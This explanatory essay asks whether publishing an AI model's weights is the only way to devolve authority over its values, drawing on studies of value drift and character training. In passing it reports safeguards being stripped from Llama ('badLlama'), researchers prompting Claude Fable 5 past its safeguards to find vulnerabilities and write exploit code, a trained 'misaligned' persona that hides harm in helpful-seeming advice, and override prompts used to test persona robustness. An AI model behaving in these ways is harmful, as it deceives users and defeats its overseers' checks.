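# Open weights and the resources needed to retrain an AI model's values

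## What is released with open weights, and where a model's values come from

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, has billions of them, and together they determine how it answers a question. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists Meta in the United States, DeepSeek in China, Mistral AI in France and TII in the United Arab Emirates as developers that publish weights. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and let people use the models over the internet.

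Anyone who can change a model's weights can change how it behaves, including how it responds to moral and political questions, so open weights have become part of an argument about power. A company that trains a widely used assistant determines, deliberately or not, what it tells people who ask about abortion or immigration. Publishing the weights seems to give others some of that control. How much they get depends on what the developer publishes and on which parts of training shape a model's values.

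### Three kinds of access

With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's computers, and people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A user can give the model instructions, such as to answer as a cautious lawyer would, but this does not change the weights. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. According to *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), OpenAI at the time let customers fine-tune the models behind ChatGPT, but restricted what data they could use and required them to upload it to its servers. The customer never holds the altered weights, so the developer can refuse a change or switch off the altered model.

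Someone who receives a model's open weights has the file itself, and can run the model on their own hardware, train it on any data they like and pass the result on without asking the developer. Nobel and colleagues give the example of "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model from which outsiders had removed the safeguards. Release is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall copies that others hold. CSET describes open models as available to anyone "with sufficient resources and expertise" to use and fine-tune them, and much of the dispute over open weights is about how many people meet that condition.

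Full openness adds the training data, training code and training settings. A recipient can look for the documents behind a particular habit of the model, or leave some of them out and train again from the beginning. They can also change the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. Nobel and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow a recipient only to adjust the existing model. They compare a trained model to a cake, since nobody can confidently work out the ingredients and the baking from the finished product. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to build a rival to the next Llama, but it matters less to someone who wants the existing model to answer a handful of moral questions differently, since fine-tuning may be enough for that. Full openness also does not reduce the cost of training from the beginning, which is far higher than the cost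 of fine-tuning.

### Open weights and open source

Companies often call open-weight models "open source", a term from software with a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, a standards body, defines the term with ten criteria. Nobel and colleagues compared these criteria with the licence of Llama 3.2, a 2024 Meta model. The licence met some of them, since it let recipients redistribute the model and publish versions derived from it. But Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence, and it banned certain uses of the model. The definition rules out both restrictions.

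Meta could fix those failures by rewriting the licence. But the definition also requires source code in the form that programmers would prefer for making changes, and a new licence would not satisfy that requirement because Meta did not release the training data. CSET also reserves "open source" for models that meet all ten criteria. It treats openness as a spectrum, and counts a model as open at all only if its weights are available.

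Licences limit what a recipient may lawfully do with the weights, but a person who ignores the licence can retrain the model just as well as one who obeys it.

Programmers who improve an open-source project can contribute their changes back to it or develop an independent version, known as a fork. Nobel and colleagues doubt that either practice carries over to a model whose data is undisclosed. They add that anyone who alters an open-weight model has to redo the work whenever the developer releases a better one. A community that retrained a model to suit its own outlook would therefore have to repeat the retraining with each better release or keep using an ageing model.

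### How training shapes a model's answers

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage contributes something different to its conduct. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a model's values as the positions underlying its answers to value-laden prompts, which call for a judgement about what ought to happen. One of their examples is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" By contrast, "What is the current immigration rate?" asks only for a fact. They estimate the model's values from the stance each answer takes, which can be support, neutral or oppose.

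**Pretraining** starts with weights set to random numbers. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. In this way the model learns language, facts and what opinions people have expressed in writing. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Given the immigration question, it might add more questions, as if writing a survey, or reply as a newspaper columnist would. Bhatia and colleagues had to append "Response:" to prompts to get their base models to treat them as questions to answer. Some values probably enter at this stage, since the developer chooses the text and the text is full of opinions. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge this, but they studied only what happens after pretraining.

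**Supervised fine-tuning.** The later training that turns a base model into an assistant goes by the name of post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to instruction x, training minimises the average of

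−log p(y | x)

over all the pairs. This quantity is small when the model finds the example response likely. The model learns the form of an answer in this way, and it also picks up whatever positions the examples contain.

Bhatia and colleagues trained copies of the same base model, a Llama 3 model with three billion weights, on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers. The researchers asked the model 50 questions about immigration, five times each, and used another model, GPT-4o, to estimate the stance of every answer. Training on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.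 People generally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so a developer can evidently set a model's stance on a political question without meaning to.

**Preference optimisation.** The next stage uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Write q for the model as it stood before this stage, p for the model in training, w for the preferred response and l for the rejected one. DPO minimises the average of

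−log σ( β · [ log( p(w | x) / q(w | x) ) − log( p(l | x) / q(l | x) ) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developer sets. Each ratio compares how probable a response is now with how probable it was at the start. The quantity falls when the preferred response gains ground on the rejected one. A third method, SimPO, drops the comparison with the starting model and asks only that the preferred response be more probable by a fixed margin.

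This stage's effect on the immigration answer depends on how the two responses differ. If one calls for tighter borders and the other for looser ones, the marking pushes the model towards a position. If both take the same position but one is clearer or more polite, the model learns clarity or politeness. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, raised support on immigration by 11 points under PPO, 2 under DPO and 18 under SimPO. They regard these changes as small and conclude that supervised fine-tuning has the most influence on a model's values, although the SimPO figure is larger than the shift that Alpaca produced.

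Developers who publish weights may release the base model, the finished assistant or both. Someone who wants to change the model's values and starts from the base model has to do all of the post-training. That used to mean mainly teaching the model to converse, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. The recipient may therefore have to rebuild skills as well as choose values. Starting from the finished assistant keeps those skills, but the recipient also has to work against the values the developer trained into it.

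### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. Instead of changing W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, for example B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A have about 131,000 entries, less than 1% as many as W. The person doing the training can share these additions as a small separate file or merge them into the full weights. However, LoRA can make only those changes to W that a product of two thin matrices can express. Experiments are needed to find out whether such changes are enough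 to alter a model's values. The figures above don't answer this, because Bhatia and colleagues adjusted all the weights.

### Subsidiarity

Arguments about who should decide a model's values often draw on subsidiarity, the principle that higher associations should leave decisions to lower ones that are able to make them, and should help them do so. Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), a Vatican letter on the social order. He thought that guilds and other associations had decayed, leaving little between the individual and the state, and that the state was overwhelmed by the tasks it had taken over from them. He called it an injustice to give a higher association work that smaller and lower ones can do, and held that every social activity ought to "furnish help to the members of the body social".

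In his 1991 letter *Centesimus Annus*, Pope John Paul II wrote that a higher community should not deprive a lower one of its functions, but "should support it in case of need". Marquette University's *Principle of Subsidiarity* reproduces the passage.

European Union law has a narrower version of subsidiarity. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, outside the areas where only the Union may act, it may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The Union's plain-language summary on EUR-Lex, *Principle of subsidiarity*, gives the purpose as keeping decisions as close to the citizen as possible. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that the rule both protects the member states' ability to act and authorises the Union to step in when they cannot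 do enough. Article 5(3) does not oblige the Union to make the member states more capable. The duty to help comes from the Catholic texts, and a person who cites subsidiarity in support of open weights may mean either version.

Conwill, Scheirer and Scheirer (2026) apply the principle of subsidiarity to technology in *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*. They distinguish three levels of control, the user, the community and the platform, and argue that control should sit at the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary. Anyone who wants to move it upwards has to justify doing so. Their own study is about the collection of personal data, but they also report a proposal, from a research magazine of the software company Red Hat, to let subsidiarity govern access to the parts of open-source AI models. Each community would receive as much access as its use requires, and control would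 go to the most local group able to decide effectively. All these versions of the principle require that the local group be able to do the task. Pius XI granted that changed conditions had put some tasks beyond small associations, and retraining a language model might be such a task.

### Two claims about release

Value authority is the power to decide which values a model acts on, when others cannot simply overrule the decision. Devolution transfers that power to a lower level, and the higher level cannot take it back at will.

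Some advocates of open weights claim that a developer can give others authority over a model's values only by releasing the weights. A developer that keeps the weights, they argue, can consult its users or offer them settings, but it still makes the final decision.

Critics claim that release in practice favours the well-resourced, because few people have the computing power, data and skill for value retraining, which means changing a model's weights so that its default conduct follows different values. Firms and states would then gain authority over models' values, while ordinary users and small communities would gain little. Release could still be the only way to devolve that authority, even if very few people can make use of it.

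## The argument that only releasing weights devolves authority over values

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still ask the public how the model should answer questions about abortion, let a business write instructions for the model, or sell fine-tuning. Advocates of release deny that any of these gives others authority over the model's values. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as devolving authority.

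### Three tests of devolution

To find out whether a developer has devolved value authority, one can ask:

- Can the developer revoke the grant whenever it likes?
- How much of the model's conduct does the grant cover?
- Who has the last word if the developer and the recipient disagree?

Under consultation, the developer hears people's views but makes the final decision itself. Under delegation, the recipient makes day-to-day decisions, but the developer can overrule them or end the arrangement. Customisation lets the recipient choose among options that the developer has drawn up, so its scope is usually narrow. If a developer made a binding promise never to remove the choice between a formal and a casual tone, for example, it would still have authority over the model's values.

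Some grants of authority are harder to revoke than others. The British Parliament devolved powers to Scotland in 1998 but kept the legal power to make laws for Scotland. Few people doubt that this was devolution, because taking the powers back would have serious political consequences. The test therefore excludes grants that a developer can end at will without serious consequences, but not those it could end only by breaking a law or a contract.

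The table applies the tests to five things a developer can offer. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a business puts before every conversation, for instance to answer in line with Catholic teaching. A constitution here is a written list of principles that the developer trains a model to follow.

| What the developer offers | Can it revoke the grant at will? | What does the grant cover? | Who has the last word? |
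|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Conduct that the model's training leaves open to instructions | The developer |
| User settings | Yes | The choices on the menu | The developer |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, since the developer keeps the altered weights | Much of the model's conduct, within the developer's rules | The developer |
| Constitution drafted by the public | Yes, unless a law or contract binds the developer | Potentially all of the model's conduct | The developer, which interprets the draft and trains the model |
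| Published weights | No, once others hold copies | Whatever the holder can change in that model | Whoever holds the copy |

Hosted fine-tuning allows almost as wide a range of changes as published weights, since it changes the weights themselves. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observed that the services available at the start of 2024 tended to be expensive and restrictive, and that the developer's implementation limited what a customer could do. A constitution drafted by the public can address any subject, but the developer turns its principles into training data and decides whether to deploy the resulting model.

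### The argument and the people who make it

Set out in steps, the case for release runs as follows:

1. Training fixes a model's dispositions, including how it answers moral and political questions.
2. If one party alone can retrain a model, that party decides the model's values.
3. A developer can withdraw every option that it offers through a hosted service.
4. A developer cannot recall weights that it has published.
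5. Therefore, a developer devolves authority over a model's values only by releasing its weights.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions, both open to challenge. The first is that the developer can withdraw hosted options at will, since the definition of devolution rules out only withdrawal at will. The second is that hosting the model and publishing its weights are the only possibilities.

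Those who argue in this direction each supply part of the case. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit organisations, come closest to the second premise. They write that developers of closed models "exercise unilateral control in determining what is and is not acceptable model behavior". They think this matters because people increasingly receive information through models, much as they do through social media platforms. Open models allow more diversity in what counts as acceptable, they argue, because developers who build on them can specify different behaviour. They do not argue that only release could spread the power to decide, and they expect other developers to be the ones who modify the models.

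In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander called open weights "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property". He described a hosted model as something a company temporarily lets people use, subject to its guidelines, and suggested that open weights could decide whether people live in the AI future as free yeomen or corporate serfs. Owning a model is broader than having authority over its values, since an owner can also keep it, lend it or use it in private. Alexander is neutral about open weights overall, and towards the end of the essay he grants that there are other ways to remain a yeoman, which he calls "fewer and harder" but does not describe.

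Alex Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. In his *Journal of Democracy* essay *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) writes that open models "move power from corporations to the public". His main example is a dissident who plans a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, her government may obtain her questions from the company. Hosted services also generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which many people under authoritarian governments cannot provide. These are reasons to run a model on one's own machine, and they would apply even if every user were content with the values the developer had trained in. Gladstein uses "only way" to mean the only way to use AI without exposing oneself, which is a different claim from the conclusion above.

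The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July, has far more support. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Meta, NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights give customers greater control because an organisation can keep its data to itself, adapt a model to its needs and avoid dependence on a single provider. When they say organisations should "own that value" which they create with AI, they mean commercial value. The letter contains no argument about who should decide a model's moral or political outlook. The signatories do clearly state the fourth premise, accepting that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

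The letter also had an immediate political purpose, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads as countering any move by the US government to ban or limit open models. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes several AI leaders speaking out against a ban around the same time. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions but do not commit to publishing any weights themselves, so OpenAI could sign while keeping the weights of its leading models private.

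### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Willison thought the signatories' worry was reasonable because of what had happened to a hosted model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which it gave to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive, which a US official confirmed came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real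 time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. It disagreed with the order but complied. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after cutting it off.

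By the time customers regained access, Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic, it stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The dispute was about cybersecurity, and nobody ordered Anthropic to change the model's values. Still, a business that had written a system prompt to give Fable 5 a particular outlook would have lost the use of the model for 19 days, wherever the business was based. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, and advises companies to check which of their internal tools depend on the suspended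 models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports a similar intervention that summer, a request that OpenAI limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The suspension supports the premise that hosted options can disappear, though it also shows that the developer may not be the one who decides. Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 running, but the US government's decision bound both the company and its customers.

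### Does control of training settle a model's values?

The first premise is too strong. Training gives a model its default behavior, but a system prompt or the software around the model can change what it does in a conversation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic made one much more restrictive than the other largely through its safeguards. A school that wants a patient tutor, or a church that wants answers from within its own tradition, might get most of what it needs from a well-written prompt.

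Advocates of release have a good answer to this. A prompt works only to the extent that the developer trained the model to follow prompts. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain instructions, or use a classifier to screen them before they reach the model. The premise could therefore say that training fixes a model's defaults and the limits within which instructions can change them. That weaker premise is enough to support the rest of the argument.

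The objection even supports the advocates' argument in one respect. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer writes the system prompt, and no company can remove it or add a classifier. This gives them lasting control over everything a prompt can change, and writing a prompt takes far less computing power, data and skill than retraining. They do need a machine that can run the model, and Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists need.

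The second premise moves from what a party can do to what it has the authority to decide. Engineers at an AI company carry out the retraining, but they do not have the final say over the model's values, because their managers can overrule them. A court, a regulator or an elected board could have the same power to overrule the company. The company would then still be able to retrain the model, but the outside body would have authority over its values.

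It is hard to check whether the company obeys. A ban on serving foreign nationals is fairly easy to monitor, since people notice when a model stops working. A shift in how a model talks about immigration is much harder to notice, and the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the developer may not intend it. The signatories of the Microsoft letter warn, in an argument about safety, that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Independent inspectors could test the model regularly, but they would need the developer's permission unless a law required it to grant access. By contrast, someone who holds a copy of the model knows that the developer cannot alter that copy remotely.

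### Could a developer bind itself?

A developer can give a customer authority over a hosted model's values without keeping the power to revoke it at will. The developer could sign a contract with a city, a school system or a religious body, promising to keep a particular version of the model running for ten years, train it on principles the customer wrote, and make no further changes without the customer's consent. A legislature could impose similar duties on every large developer. The customer would have final authority over the model's values, and the developer could take that authority back only by breaking the contract or the law.

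Such a contract would meet the definition of devolution. It would also be more useful to many communities than a file of weights, because the developer would supply the computing power and skill. None of the advocates discussed above considers one, though it is the most direct challenge to their conclusion.

They could object that a legal promise protects the customer only as far as it can be enforced. The developer could go bankrupt or decide that compensation was cheaper than keeping an old model running, and a court might award the customer money instead of the model. A small community would find it hard to sue a large company. For the reasons given above, it might also struggle to prove that the company had changed the model's conduct.

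A contract would not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026 either, because Anthropic was legally bound to obey the directive even if that meant breaking a promise to a customer. Governments can restrict open models too, and anyone who holds a copy is still subject to the law. But the directive took effect through one letter to one company. To withdraw an open model, a government would have to find every copy and deal with everyone who had one, including people in other countries.

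A binding contract protects a community from a developer that changes its mind, provided that the courts work and the community can afford to use them. A copy of the weights protects the community even if neither condition holds, and also gives it some protection against governments. If devolution requires only that the developer cannot withdraw the grant at will, both arrangements qualify. The claim that only releasing weights devolves authority needs a stricter definition, under which the recipient must not depend on the developer's continued cooperation at all.

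### What a developer can still withdraw after publication

The fourth premise is correct about copies that people already hold. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer can at most work with the websites that distribute a model to stop further downloads. They cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence that restrictions on who may have a model are hard to enforce.

But many people who use open models do not hold a copy. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish running a model on one's own hardware from running it on a general cloud service or on a platform that specialises in hosting models. Specialised platforms know which models their customers use, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring or moderation with them. A community that retrained an open model and ran it on such a platform would depend on the platform much as Anthropic's customers depend on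 Anthropic. It could move to another platform if it had kept its own copy, but its authority over the model's values would still be less secure than the premise suggests.

Governments may also find it easier to act on companies than on individual holders of the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

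Releasing one model's weights does not entitle anyone to the next one's, and a developer that has released weights for years can stop. Astral Codex Ten puts the best open model about six months behind the best closed models. Alexander also expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long term, because he thinks governments will ban them after the first serious disaster. If he is right, people would keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind the models everyone else used.

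An ageing model may still be worth having. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier experiments. A customer whose school or clinic relied on a retired model would have to accept its replacement and whatever values the developer had trained into it. The holder of an open model can decide when to replace it. Published weights therefore give their holders permanent authority over a model, but that model becomes less useful over time, and the holders gain no influence over the newer models that most people use.

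### Routes other than publication

Finally, the argument assumes that a developer must either host a model under its own control or publish it. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, was one attempt to share decisions about values without releasing the model. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions. Anthropic turned the statements with wide support into a constitution and trained a model on it.

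This gave members of the public a say at the stage where a model acquires its values, and they needed no computing power or technical skill. It was still a consultation by the three tests, because Anthropic set up the exercise, settled the final wording and chose what to do with the trained model. An advocate of release could add that even a binding vote produces one constitution for everyone, so a minority that loses gets the majority's values. If that minority had a copy of the weights, it could in principle train a model to its own values.

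Could such an exercise be made binding? Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, list several ways of sharing control over AI without publishing weights. Their main concern is that release may become too dangerous for the most capable models, so they look for other means to the same ends. They suggest:

- citizens' assemblies, whose members a lottery selects to represent the affected population, to advise on or decide questions about AI;
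- oversight boards inside AI companies, with members whom the public or its representatives choose;
- a "golden share", a single share that can outvote all the others, which a trust would hold under the direction of a representative committee;
- regulation by democratic governments, for example a requirement to obtain authorisation before releasing a large model.

Citizens' assemblies that only advise would leave the final decision to the developer, as Collective Constitutional AI did. The committee holding the golden share would have much more power, because it could overrule the company's other shareholders and the managers could not abolish its vote when they disliked the result. If its powers extended to training, it would have the final say over a wide range of decisions.

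The golden share would still fall short of devolution in one respect, because the committee would decide for all of the model's users at once. Authority would pass from a company to a representative body, but a village or a congregation would have no more power than before to set its own model's values. Seger and colleagues divide the democratisation of AI into the democratisation of development, use, profits and governance. They conclude that open-sourcing does most for development and least for governance, meaning decisions about how people build, use and regulate AI. On this account, release lets some people make a different model, while the golden share gives the public power over the model that the company runs for everyone.

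Other writers want hosted systems to leave more decisions to local groups. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that users and communities should keep the capacity to decide which goals an AI system pursues. They distinguish guidance that a person has agreed to from goals that others define on the person's behalf, and they favour oversight by many legitimate centres rather than one. A company could offer all of this through a hosted service. But it could also withdraw a community's choice of goals later, so the proposal would devolve authority only with the kind of binding commitment described above.

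The clearest counterexample to the argument is a private transfer of weights. Seger and colleagues suggest "gated download", in which a developer gives parts of a model to recipients it has vetted and marks each copy so that it can trace leaks. They have researchers and companies in mind, but a developer could do the same for a university, a church or a regional government. The recipient could retrain the model and keep running it even if the developer changed its mind. A contract might require the recipient to delete the file in some circumstances, but the developer would have to go to court to enforce it. This would transfer as much authority to the recipients as publication would. The argument therefore supports a claim about handing over weights, whether privately or by publication.

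Advocates of publication can object that the developer would choose the recipients. Seger and colleagues see the same problem in access for researchers. They expect companies to favour partners who serve their commercial interests, and they warn of "independence by permissions", where outsiders do good work but can study only the questions the developer permits. They propose that a body representing several groups decide who gets access. Publication avoids this selection, which is a strong reason to prefer it where it is safe. However, the developer still decides which model to publish, if any, and when. Seger and colleagues think private laboratories should probably share that decision too.

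## When a change of values counts as meaningful

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change them, but some changes don't affect the model's values. Suppose a small religious community believes its members should try to reconcile before they take a dispute to court, and it fine-tunes an open model on its own writings. The model now greets people warmly and quotes scripture. But when a member asks what to do about a neighbour's fence that crosses the boundary, it still suggests starting with a lawyer's letter.

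### Five tests

Value retraining has a stricter aim, which is that the model's default conduct should follow different values. Five tests show how far an attempt has succeeded:

1. The model follows the new values by default, without an instruction in the prompt to do so.
2. It follows them in cases that the training data did not contain.
3. It goes on following them under pressure, for example when a user tells it to drop the act, or after later fine-tuning for some other purpose.
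4. It keeps its abilities, and its conduct on unrelated matters stays the same.
5. The values are those that the community chose.

The fifth test connects retraining to value authority, because a company could pass the other four with values that nobody in the community holds. Those four are matters of degree. Users can talk commercial models out of some of their trained conduct, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a community's model resist every such attempt. It is fairer to require that the new values hold about as well as the developer's values did in the original model.

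The community's model may keep its new tone in every conversation and lose none of its abilities, but it fails the fifth test because the community chose a view about disputes and the training changed only how the model speaks. Tone isn't always superficial, though, since a community that values gentleness might choose a gentle manner for its own sake.

Suppose that after further training, the model agrees with a survey statement that people should attempt reconciliation before going to court. This is closer to a meaningful change, but the model may still recommend the lawyer's letter. Even people's survey answers predict their choices imperfectly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, gave 65 Vietnamese respondents survey questions about ten values, along with matching dilemmas that forced a choice. The survey answers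 significantly predicted the choices for six of the ten values, although a sample this small could easily miss a real link for the other four. Language models also tend to avoid direct questions about values. One small Llama model refused 10% of them when prompted to answer as a person living in a particular country, and 30% when the prompt contained a fuller profile of that country's values.

Suppose a retrained model handles a community's letters and accounts. When a tenant owes rent, the model drafts an invitation to talk before it suggests a debt collector, even though nobody has asked it a moral question. This kind of behavior is the best evidence that retraining has worked. It is also the hardest to produce, because the training data cannot cover every task.

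### How training data moves a model's stance

The earlier figures on immigration come from a larger experiment. Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family (3 and 8 billion weights) and two from the Qwen 3 family (4 and 8 billion). They tested the models on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and climate change. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. They filtered out purely factual prompts and turned statements into questions.

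The scoring worked as it did for immigration, with GPT-4o estimating the stance of each answer. The model's value on a topic T is then

v(T) = the average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

over all questions and answers on T. The researchers call the change in one of these probabilities across a training stage its drift magnitude. Its drift time is the share of the training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

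Supervised fine-tuning caused early shifts on the other topics too, as it had on immigration, and the shifts followed the stance of the training examples. Of the WildChat conversations that touched on the test topics, 72% were neutral, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model that wrote the replies. A community that uses ready-made conversations to teach a base model to chat may therefore also teach it an AI company's caution, and fail the fifth test without noticing.

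For preference optimisation, the researchers used two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Their conclusion that this stage barely changes a model's values fits the results on abortion, where UltraFeedback raised support by 5 percentage points under PPO, 7 under DPO and 11 under SimPO. It fits the results on climate change less well, since DPO raised support by only 1 point but PPO raised it by 20 and SimPO by 27.

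The shifts are small because the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets usually take much the same position and differ in length, tone or style. A community that trained its model on a standard preference dataset would mostly change the model's tone.

To find out what clearer pairs would do, Bhatia and colleagues built their own dataset. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one response in support of a position and one against it. They ran the training twice, first marking the supportive responses as better and then the opposing ones. The outcome on immigration for the smaller Llama model depended on the method:

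- PPO changed almost nothing. Support stayed level in one run and fell by 2 points in the other. When the researchers weakened PPO's penalty, the model moved further.
- DPO strengthened support, which was already common in the model's answers. When the marking favoured opposition, which had been rare, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- SimPO raised support by a modest 15 points when the marking favoured it. Changing SimPO's margin made little difference.

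Preference pairs can change a model's values if the two responses in each pair differ clearly in values, but they work best when they favor a position the model already tends to take. A community with an unusual outlook would probably do better to start with supervised fine-tuning on its own examples.

The experiment applies the first test well, since the researchers asked their questions without telling the model what stance to take. It applies the second only in part, because the questions were new but covered the same topics as the training. The fine-tuned models scored no lower on four standard ability tests. The researchers did not try to argue the models out of their positions. Stances are also a limited measure of values, because two models can take the same stance for different reasons. One might support immigration for economic growth and another out of mercy, and the two would score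 the same until a case arose in which growth and mercy conflict.

### Training a character

In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues tried to change more than a model's positions on set topics. AI companies use "character training" to give their assistants traits such as curiosity, but have not disclosed the full method. Maiya and colleagues published an open version and applied it to three finished assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

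The researchers trained each model towards 11 personas in turn. Eight are mostly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more directly about values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harm in seemingly helpful advice.

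The training has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. One in the humorous constitution begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the teacher's answers as preferred and the model's own as rejected.
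3. The model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for an encyclopedia-style biography covering its beliefs, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune the model on the resulting 12,000 transcripts.

Both rounds of training used LoRA, so adding a small set of weights can be enough to change a model's character.

Maiya and colleagues measured a model's character by the choices it made, because asking it to describe itself is unreliable. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and answer an ordinary user's prompt without naming the trait it had chosen. GLM 4.5 Air then judged which trait it had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to calculate an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each of about 150 traits. Training raised the ratings of traits that fitted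 the constitution and lowered those of their opposites, even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour. The three models also became more alike. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The new characters held up well against prompts meant to break them. The researchers added instructions such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in line with its "real identity", and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from the response. The fine-tuned models stayed in character more reliably than models given a persona only through a system prompt, which often fell back into the style of a generic assistant. In another trial, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the retrained model continued it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the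 classifier's score for recognising the persona was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the third stage of training, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

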